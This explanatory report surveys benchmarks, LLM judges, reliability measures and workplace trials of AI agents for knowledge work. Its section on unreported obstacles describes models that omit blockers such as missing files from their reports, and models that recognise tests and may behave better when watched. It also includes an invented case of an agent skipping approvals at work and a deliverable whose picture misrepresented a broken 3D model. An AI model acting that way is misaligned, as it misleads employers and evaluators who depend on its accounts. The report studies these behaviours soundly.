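One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The client supplies a recorded voiceover and a written brief asking for a video that explains the company's process and builds trust in the brand. The model has to decide what to show, draw it, animate it and match it to the speech. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety found that newer models' animations were smoother and better matched to the audio, but judged that a client would not accept even the version by Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested.

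Three people compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The share that passes is the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful grading than it seems, because nearly every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

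In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4%. In the next large update, in July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the figure first published for Fable 5, 16.1%.) The Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds, which included up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over thirty professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and succeeded on 38 of 240, so the average cost per acceptable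 deliverable was at most about $950.

### Why the scores differ

The table shows the best published score on each benchmark at different dates.

| Date | GDPval: wins or ties | APEX-Agents: all criteria met | Remote Labor Index: automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% | | 2.5% |
| January 2026 | | 24.0% | |
| February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| April 2026 | 84.9% | | |
| July 2026 | | | 15.8% |
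| September 2026 | | 68.6% (version 1.1) | |
| October 2026 | | 82.4% (version 1.1) | |

The medical equipment quote consists of text and numbers, which language models handle well. To make the tree-care advertisement, a model has to operate animation software and judge whether the result looks right. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures in 2025 to agents that couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when this meant looking at something complex or interactive. For example, an agent that can't see that a house changes shape between two drawings will submit them, though a person would notice the error within seconds.

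The price-earnings ratio is easier to produce than either, yet in February 2026 scores on APEX-Agents were far below those on GDPval. One reason is that the agent has to search for its information. Another is that it fails a task if it misses one criterion out of four, whereas on GDPval a quote with a small mistake can still beat a professional's. In January, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on APEX-Agents but passed only 24.0% of the tasks.

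Task selection also affects scores. The professionals who wrote the tasks in APEX-Agents made them harder for the agents of 2025, which partly explains the low initial scores. The same agents would probably have scored higher if the tasks had been whatever those professionals did on an ordinary workday.

The length of the projects in the Remote Labor Index may not explain its low scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, but its scores were in the middle. Three averages aren't enough to tell whether length matters, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways. A test with thousands of tasks of different lengths gives better evidence.

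### Ratings by workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, ran such a test at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. The July 2026 revision covers 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, about a third of the list. They kept only tasks that involve text and on which a language model would save at least 10% of the time, by GPT-4's estimate. For each task they prepared one or two concrete cases containing all the necessary information, and gave each case to five of 41 language models, which had to answer in at most 700 words.

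People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, judging them as a manager would. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The researchers collected more than 60,000 ratings. Across all the models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

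These averages include small and old models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models available produced a usable answer roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. Throughout this period, they reached 80% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

Success also varied between occupations, though less than between the three benchmarks. The table shows six of the 22 occupational groups and how long each group's tasks take a person on average.

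| Group of occupations | Usable without edits | Average human time |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The top row covers only the text-based part of a repairer's job, so it doesn't show that language models are good at repairing boilers. That part may be small, and is perhaps easier than the text-based part of a lawyer's job. The figure for legal work is less certain than most because it comes from only 600 ratings.

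Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks, depending on their length. They regard this as an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025, and they see reasons to expect a slowdown. Progress was much faster on GDPval, where the best win-or-tie rate rose by 37 percentage points in about half a year, compared with 8 to 10 points a year for success on the MIT tasks. One likely reason is that the models in the MIT study only wrote answers, while those on GDPval could also search the web, run code and create files, and models improved quickly at using such tools.

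### Whether longer work is harder to automate

A model's time horizon, as METR uses the term, is a length of human work, so it is only useful if longer tasks are harder for models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on a collection of mostly technical tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. For each model, they fitted a curve of the form

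P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T))

where T is the human time, α reflects the model's general ability, and β is negative if success falls with length. The 50% horizon is the value of T at which the curve crosses 50%. For o3, a model from 2025, it was about 110 minutes. Since 2019 the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, or more than tripled every year.

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on this update, horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year. Estimates of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, range from about 12 to 14.5 hours. METR doesn't measure every new model, and it publishes some measurements well after a model's release.

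The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about one hour. If the model had made errors at a constant rate per hour of work, with its chance of success halving every twelve hours, its 80% horizon would have been almost four hours. The difference suggests that it failed at some short tasks for reasons other than length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning as an example of work that is quick for people but hard for AI, and notes that AI quickly does some tasks that would take people extremely long.

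Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their MIT ratings and got a much flatter one than METR's, with an estimated slope (β) of −0.27 compared with −1.08. If a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time, making the task ten times longer lowers its success rate to about 34% with METR's slope, but only to about 53% with the slope from the MIT ratings.

Mertens and colleagues call progress along a steep curve a crashing wave and progress along a flat curve a rising tide. If the curve is steep, each new model almost always succeeds at tasks just beyond the old horizon, where the previous model almost always failed. People in the affected jobs would have little warning, but they could estimate roughly when AI would reach their tasks from how long those tasks take. If the curve is flat, AI improves a little every year at short and long tasks alike, so workers could infer almost nothing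 from a task's length about when AI will take it over.

A flat curve also makes the time horizon a misleading measure of progress. With a slope of −0.27, a model that improves from 60% to 66% on every task has a time horizon ten times longer. The MIT data accordingly give a doubling time of only 2.7 months, although people using these models would not have noticed a dramatic improvement every quarter. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

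When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken the freelancer, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. The models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. The evidence for this pattern is still limited because the three newest models together had only about 73 successes.

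**How the choice of tasks changes the slope.** All three results can be right if the benchmarks differ in which kinds of work make up their short and long tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds at 90% of short spreadsheet tasks and 70% of long ones, and at 20% of short animation tasks and 10% of long ones. Success falls with length in both kinds of work. But if spreadsheets make up half of a benchmark's short tasks and three quarters of its long ones, and animation makes up the rest, the overall success rate is 55% at both lengths. A benchmark with as many kinds of work as the Remote Labor Index can easily hide an effect of length in this way.

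METR's tasks are more alike, since most are technical and a computer could score every one in the original set. Longer tasks of this kind often have more steps, so errors can compound, and we would expect the success rate to fall as tasks get longer.

Mixing different kinds of work can't fully explain the flat curve in the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope separately for each of 22 occupational groups. It was clearly negative in half of them, but even the steepest slope, for personal care and service, was only −0.39. For computer and mathematical occupations, whose work is closest to METR's tasks, it was −0.29.

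Mertens and colleagues checked several other explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. METR's set includes tasks that take a few seconds, which models almost always get right, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers may also have misjudged how long the tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think it more likely that the kind of task matters, because METR's tasks mostly have a definite solution, such as finding a bug, while their own often have many acceptable answers.

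Another possible reason is that much of the time a task takes a person may go on work the model doesn't have to do. Suppose the owner of the kitchen shop needs two days to write a one-page comparison of suppliers, and spends most of that time phoning them for prices. In a test like the MIT study, the prompt already includes the prices, so the task counts as two days of work, but the model only does the part that takes a person an hour. In METR's tasks, the agent has to do most of what the person did. Mertens and colleagues argue that their 700-word limit should, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks. But it also meant that the models didn't have to produce the long documents in which errors can accumulate.

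Even on METR's own tasks, the effect of length on difficulty is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that among tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose about as METR's method assumes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

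An employer can therefore use task length to compare similar tasks, such as a small software change and a large one, provided the agent has to do all the steps. But task length is a poor guide to whether AI will automate bookkeeping before video editing.

### Which kinds of work score high and low

Models score highest when they are given the information they need and the output is text, a spreadsheet or code. This describes most of GDPval and the text-based office tasks in the MIT study, as well as some of the few early successes on the Remote Labor Index, which included written reports and interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models did well at certain audio and image jobs, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, making sound effects for a retro video game, and designing logos.

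Agents have scored lowest on work in which many visual details have to fit together, such as architectural plans, 3D models and animation. At the start of 2026 they also scored low on work that requires searching through cluttered files, but they have since improved at it considerably.

Occupations are harder to rank than kinds of work. Law came last of the 22 groups in the MIT study, yet on APEX-Agents it had the highest score of the three jobs in September 2026. Investment banking had the lowest score that month, although in January the best agent had passed more tasks in banking than any agent had in law or consulting. In the MIT study, AI models produced usable answers to 57% of the tasks in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, because the study tested them only on writing. The Remote Labor Index includes the drawings and models that designers actually produce, and even the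 best agent failed at most of those.

Some of the weaknesses are also disappearing quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an announcement from September 2026, reports results on several skills that matter for freelance projects. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9%, compared to 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of converting string quartet sheet music into digital notation, it scored 0.84 out of 1, compared to 0.19 for Sol. The gain was much smaller on OpenAI's internal design tasks, from 47.4% for Sol to 50.0% for Astra.

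## What benchmark scores leave out

GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks, but an office that adopted it could not expect usable results on the same share of its own work. The office might do other kinds of work, and its staff would have to explain context that GDPval's prompts already included. It might also have a stricter standard than the graders, or need the model to get the same task right every day.

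### Which work the benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work people do in the United States. The researchers sampled about 10,000 tasks and had a language model match each one to O\*NET's 23 job families and its 41 general work activities, such as getting information or working with computers. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed on about 90% of the matches.

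Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, mainly programming. Computing and mathematics employs 7.6% of US workers. The study also found that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks and law for 0.3%. Pay doesn't explain the choice either. According to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, US managers earn about $1.3 trillion a year in total, more than twice as much as people in computing and mathematics. Wang and colleagues think benchmark authors favour programming because its tasks are easy to state and its results are easy to check.

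Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 work activities. GDPval has the widest coverage of any single benchmark, with 11 job families and 24 activities. This measure is lenient, because a job family counts as covered if even one task matches it. Outside computing, business and office work, most of the tasks that agents attempted had six steps or fewer.

The figures also depend heavily on who matches benchmarks to activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same list of 41 activities and ten times as many benchmarks (452), but finds that they cover only 24 activities. Even that count includes some doubtful matches, such as listing MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, under "assisting and caring for others". But both studies find that benchmarks cover management poorly, so this result probably doesn't depend on the method.

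Coverage can be just as limited within one occupation. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), AI scores 0.91 on tasks from the work of human resources managers, but those tasks cover only two of the ten work activities the study considers relevant to the job. A company that took the score as a measure of the whole job would be guessing about the other eight activities.

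Wang and colleagues accept that programming matters far beyond the software industry, since an agent that writes good code can use it to clean up a spreadsheet or sort invoices. But they add that general programming tests miss much of what is particular to other fields. Gaps in coverage matter less to an employer who only wants to know about one kind of work. An insurer considering an agent for claims needs a good test of claims handling, however much of the economy other benchmarks cover.

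In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose that benchmark authors state more exactly what a score measures. They consider labels such as "legal" or "healthcare" too broad and "summarisation" too narrow. They sorted 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 work activities that recur across occupations, including analysis, inspection, record-keeping, advising and coordination. A benchmark author would name the activity, describe the setting (the materials, the tools, the model's role and the stage of the workflow), and say which work product the graders scored.

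Hua and colleagues examine a GDPval task in which the model acts as a federal grants manager and must create a tool for assessing applicants' risk. Graders compare the tool with one made by a professional. Hua and colleagues classify the task as mainly inspection and design. A good result is evidence that the model can produce a specified compliance document, but not that it can administer grants, because nobody uses the tool to review an application, approve it or file the decision. They also point out that GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation.

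In another example, from the OfficeQA Pro benchmark, a model has to find figures on defence spending in old US Treasury bulletins and adjust them for inflation. The benchmark scores only the final number. At work, an analyst would also hand over the sources and the calculation so that a colleague could check them. Two models with the same score could therefore leave a reviewer with very different amounts of checking to do.

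Clearer labels would stop some exaggerated claims, but they wouldn't make scores better at predicting what happens at work. Hua and colleagues leave validating their 18 activities to later research and still want deployment evidence for any claim about productivity. They defend benchmarks on the grounds that anyone can repeat them and compare systems, whereas deployment studies are expensive, local and often private.

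### Information that comes with the task

Even a task from the right occupation may be easier in a test than at work. GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the model a single prompt, with no colleagues to ask and no company rules beyond those in the task files.

Suppose a customer of the kitchen shop wants a refund for a kettle bought 35 days ago, and the written policy allows 30 days. Everyone on the team knows the shop refunds this make regardless of the date, because the supplier has admitted the lids crack. If a test's author put this exception in the prompt, the task would be easy. If the author left it out, graders would mark a refusal as correct. Neither version measures whether an agent would discover the exception.

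Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that in its experience, models have trouble inferring what the user wants, respecting unstated constraints, and anticipating the long-term consequences of their changes, so people have to step in. More capable models don't necessarily have less trouble. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that most user feedback was negative. This is one commentator's reading of other people's reactions, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

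A test can let a model use information that nobody would have had at work. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still ahead. A newer model with web access can look up what happened.

For some work, complete instructions are realistic. A freelancer often gets only a written brief and a few files, so providing complete instructions makes the Remote Labor Index lose less realism than GDPval. A company can also write down its unwritten rules for the agent. This adds to the fixed cost of adaptation, but missing context then no longer limits what the agent can do, provided that the company remembers to include the rules the work depends on.

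### Scores that are too low

The conditions of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the first evaluations on the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour for projects that had taken freelancers an average of 29 hours, and their environments included little of the relevant software. One scaffold strongly encouraged agents to make videos with Veo 3, a video generator that had trouble rendering text, so every model that used it had the same trouble in its videos.

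How much difference this made is unclear. The researchers extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 4%. The much larger improvement in July 2026 came when newer models, larger budgets and a critic agent were introduced together. According to the Center for AI Safety, the critic helps because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The center plans to study the effect of the budget separately.

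Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents had a similar problem in early 2026. Its scaffold offered 79 tools, many of which wrapped well-known Python libraries that the models could probably have used more easily directly. The agent also had to manage this long list while doing the task. Brand and Burnham expected an ordinary coding scaffold to do better.

Mistakes in a test can also lower scores. The benchmark τ-bench simulates customer service by having an agent talk to customers and change records in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the answer key, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed those tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and accuracy rose significantly.

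A weak scaffold can make a benchmark score too low, and tidy instructions can make it too high, but an employer cannot assume that the two errors cancel out. A better scaffold helps an agent do more with the information it has, but it doesn't supply exceptions that only employees know about. In routine programming, the instructions and the code contain most of what matters, so a weak scaffold may be the larger problem and the score may be too low. In customer disputes, the missing context may matter more.

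### Language models as graders

Human grading is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index. The judge is an agent that inspects the AI's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its acceptance threshold to match human graders' results for four earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of the time overall. They then used the judge on two newer models.

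| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Smallest possible share of bad work that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 11.4% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables, while the judge accepted about 43. Even if the judge accepted all 15 that people accepted, it also accepted about 28 of the 225 that people rejected, or 12.4%. For the four earlier models, that share was at most about 3.4%, because the judge accepted only about 3% of their deliverables. The judge's false acceptance rate was therefore more than three times as high for GPT-5.5 as for the earlier models.

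A likely reason is that the newer models' failures are less obvious. Many of the early deliverables were corrupted or incomplete, which a judge can notice without much skill. For a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but was made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its geometry to discover the problem. The Center for AI Safety notes that current agents are worst at using such software, so an agent acting as a judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades.

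The judge nevertheless ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. A large error can leave a ranking unchanged if it affects the models similarly or favours the better ones. The judge overrated both newer models by 10 to 12 percentage points, but people had also ranked them well above the older ones. The order of the two newer models was less certain, since the judge accepted only about two more deliverables from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5.

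This is enough for an employer who has already decided to use AI and wants to know which model to buy. An employer deciding whether to use AI at all must compare the success rate with a fixed threshold, and the error doesn't cancel in that comparison. If a person can do a task in an hour and review the model's attempt in nine minutes, trying the model first saves time on average when it succeeds more than 15% of the time. At the judge's figure of 17.9%, the expected time is about 58 minutes, so the employer would go ahead. At the human figure of 6.25%, the expected time is about 65 minutes, so the employer would lose an average of about five minutes per task.

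Models' rankings can also change with the version of the benchmark. In October 2026 Cognition replaced its coding benchmark with a version that has larger tasks and stricter grading. All six models compared on both versions scored lower on the new one, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and stayed in first place, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and dropped from third place to last. Because Cognition changed the tasks and the grading together, the comparison can't separate their effects. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the judge, the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty among the things that can change both the ranking of agents and the decision to deploy them.

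LLM judges are probably more accurate on work that is easier to inspect. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. Brand and Burnham consider an LLM judge reasonable for APEX-Agents, where it checks an answer for specific facts, though at first it also accepted hedged answers. Human graders are an imperfect standard too, and Brand and Burnham say little is known about whether GDPval's graders judged the work as paying customers would, or whether appearances swayed them.

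An employer can roughly estimate how much of a model's work is acceptable without having people grade all of it. The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables, so people could recheck only those, plus a small random sample of the rest to see whether it had rejected good work. They would have to repeat this for each new model, because the judge's errors on old models did not predict its errors on new ones.

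### Consistency over repeated runs

Two agents could each complete 80% of refunds correctly but fail in different ways. One might always succeed with eight kinds of refund and always fail with the other two, while the other has an 80% chance of success with every kind. A shop could give the first agent those eight kinds and have its employees do the rest. With the second agent, any refund might be wrong, so somebody would have to check them all.

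Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a formula for outcome consistency:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. The term for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example, the first agent has a consistency of 1 and the second has (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that fails at everything also gets a 1, so the measure is only useful together with the average score.

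The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. Outcome consistency is one of their twelve measures, which they group under four headings.

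| Heading | What the measures compare | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Results, actions taken, order of actions, and time and cost across repeated runs | Low consistency of results for all models; similar actions, but in varying order |
| Robustness (3) | Accuracy with and without tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with failures and new formats; sensitivity to wording varies widely |
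| Predictability (3) | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Confidence is more accurate on average, but doesn't always separate successes from failures |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability, which averages the first three headings, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from this average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise score very well.

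Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One proposed explanation is that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they reliably fail tasks that are too hard for them.

Sensitivity to wording matters in customer service, where one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". A test with one fixed wording per task doesn't measure whether a model can handle both. Many models handled a broken tool better than a reworded request, though the newest ones had improved modestly.

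Inconsistency would be less of a problem if agents' confidence scores showed where they were likely to be wrong, because employees could then check only the doubtful cases. For this, an agent's confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every refund and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which refunds to check. Recent models had generally improved at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest had become worse.

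The formula partly supports the objection that a separate measure of reliability becomes unnecessary once agents are capable enough. If the average success rate is 95%, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81, and at 99% it can't be lower than 0.96. At 80%, however, it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, and the average alone doesn't show where an agent falls in that range. GPT-5.2's results on APEX-Agents, for example, varied a great deal from run to run.

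The results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and include only 26 airline tasks. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are several releases behind those of December 2026, so today's agents may well be more consistent. How consistent an agent must be depends on how the employer uses it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person approves its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

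### Unreported obstacles and awareness of being tested

People who approve an agent's work rely partly on the agent's own account of it. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception", though an agent can leave out an obstacle without intending to deceive.

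Suppose the kitchen shop asks an agent for a list of October parcels that arrived late, and the courier's file for the last week of the month is missing. A good employee would deliver the list for the rest of the month and mention the gap. An agent that delivers the same list without comment has handled the available data equally well, but the shop will believe that no parcels were late in the last week. In a test, the grader knows the file is missing because the researchers removed it, but at work the agent may be the only one who knows.

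Two agents with the same score can therefore leave very different numbers of hidden errors. Suppose each does 90 out of 100 jobs properly and an obstacle spoils the other ten. If one agent reports the obstacle in eight of those cases, employees who rely on its reports will miss two bad results. If the other reports it in four, they will miss six. To find those six, they would have to check the jobs the agent reported as finished, which would take much of the time it was supposed to save.

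GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being tested, according to the system card highlights reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such signs include remarks in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They are an imperfect measure, since a model can recognise a test without writing this down. Transformer, a publication about AI, made this point in September about GPT-6 Astra, which mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessors even though it wrote down less of its reasoning. It may therefore have recognised tests more often than its written reasoning showed.

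Testers have to assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. In an invented example, an agent skips a required approval in 10% of cases when it treats the work as real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will observe a rate of 1%. If its successor recognises every test, they will observe 0%, although its conduct at work is no better. Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-6 Astra before its release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

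A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, and the problem is smaller for tests of ability. A model that can't value a company won't manage it just because it recognises a test. But it might check its figures more carefully than in ordinary use, which would make its capability score somewhat too high as well. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that evaluations are likely to mislead more over time, so similar scores for a new model mean that developers are losing ground. The tests themselves can't confirm this judgement about the trend.

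In OpenAI's tests, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and additional instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An employer could write similar instructions, such as asking the agent to list every file it couldn't open. But these improvements also come from tests that the models may have recognised.

An employer can use its own work to check whether an agent reports the obstacles it meets. Before giving an agent two hundred closed refund cases, the kitchen shop could remove the courier's record from twenty of them and count how often the agent says the record is missing. Real cases, with the shop's own files and its customers' spelling mistakes, probably look less like a test than researchers' prompts do.

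## Trials with people at work

In a trial, researchers give an AI system to some people at work and compare their results with those of people who work without it. Unlike a benchmark, which grades a model's output, a trial measures how people perform with the system, including the time they spend writing instructions, checking drafts and fixing mistakes.

The most reliable trials are randomised, meaning chance decides who gets the system. Otherwise, the people who take up a new tool may differ from the rest in ways that affect their results. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where support workers with low customer ratings used a new AI assistant more than those with high ratings did. A simple comparison of heavy and light users would have made the assistant look worse than it was.

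### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) carried out a much-cited early study of a language model at work. A company introduced an assistant based on a GPT model in stages to staff who gave technical support to business customers. The researchers could therefore compare staff who already had the assistant with staff who were still waiting for it. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because it assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the assistant.

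Staff with the assistant resolved more problems per hour, and the less experienced and less skilled gained the most. The quality of service did not change on average. Ni and colleagues describe the study's evidence as consistent with the assistant spreading the habits of the most capable staff to everyone else.

In early 2024 Alibaba ran a randomised trial that gave a drafting assistant to about half of 5,940 support workers, all in their first year. The assistant suggests a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker can send, edit or ignore. Workers with access identified the problem 8.2% faster, but this shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about six seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before, probably because Alibaba had not changed its rules on what workers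 may offer them.

The effect was small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions in every chat, rather than in none, would shorten chats by 4.2%.

The effect also varied widely between workers. Among the fifth with the lowest ratings before the trial, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points and shortened chats by 5.9%. Among the fifth with the highest ratings, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more customers had to come back. These workers used the assistant least, so they were probably not relying on it too much. When they used it, they spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well, though the trial did not test this explanation directly.

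In August 2024 Alibaba tested a system closer to automation, in which an AI agent conducts standard chats itself while a worker supervises and takes over when necessary. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which covered 680,676 chats and 647 workers, 302 of whom had the agent. Only 5.8% of the chats were standard enough for the agent.

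In those chats, customers whose workers had the agent finished 16.8% sooner but gave ratings 0.41 points lower. In the other chats, which people still handled alone, ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. A test of only the agent's chats would have missed this improvement. Across all chats, the average duration fell by 3.2% and ratings did not change significantly.

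The table shows what happened in the 11,069 chats that the agent started. It compares each kind of chat with similar chats that workers handled without the agent.

| How the chat went | Share | Duration | Rating | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No significant change |
| Monitoring software called in the worker because the problem was beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
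| The worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Monitoring software called in the worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |

When the agent failed, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. A customer who has already explained the problem to no effect is also harder to satisfy. Workers who took over at that stage wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers, perhaps because they thought they could no longer satisfy the customer. These comparisons are less certain than the main results because customers did not become frustrated at random, and some of them might have been hard for anyone to satisfy.

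The first row would look like a success on a benchmark that checks whether the agent resolved the problem. Customers didn't come back more often, yet they rated these chats almost as badly as those in which they had become frustrated. Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is how the agent communicated.

### Perceived and measured speed

METR's first trial with software developers had a surprising result that is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

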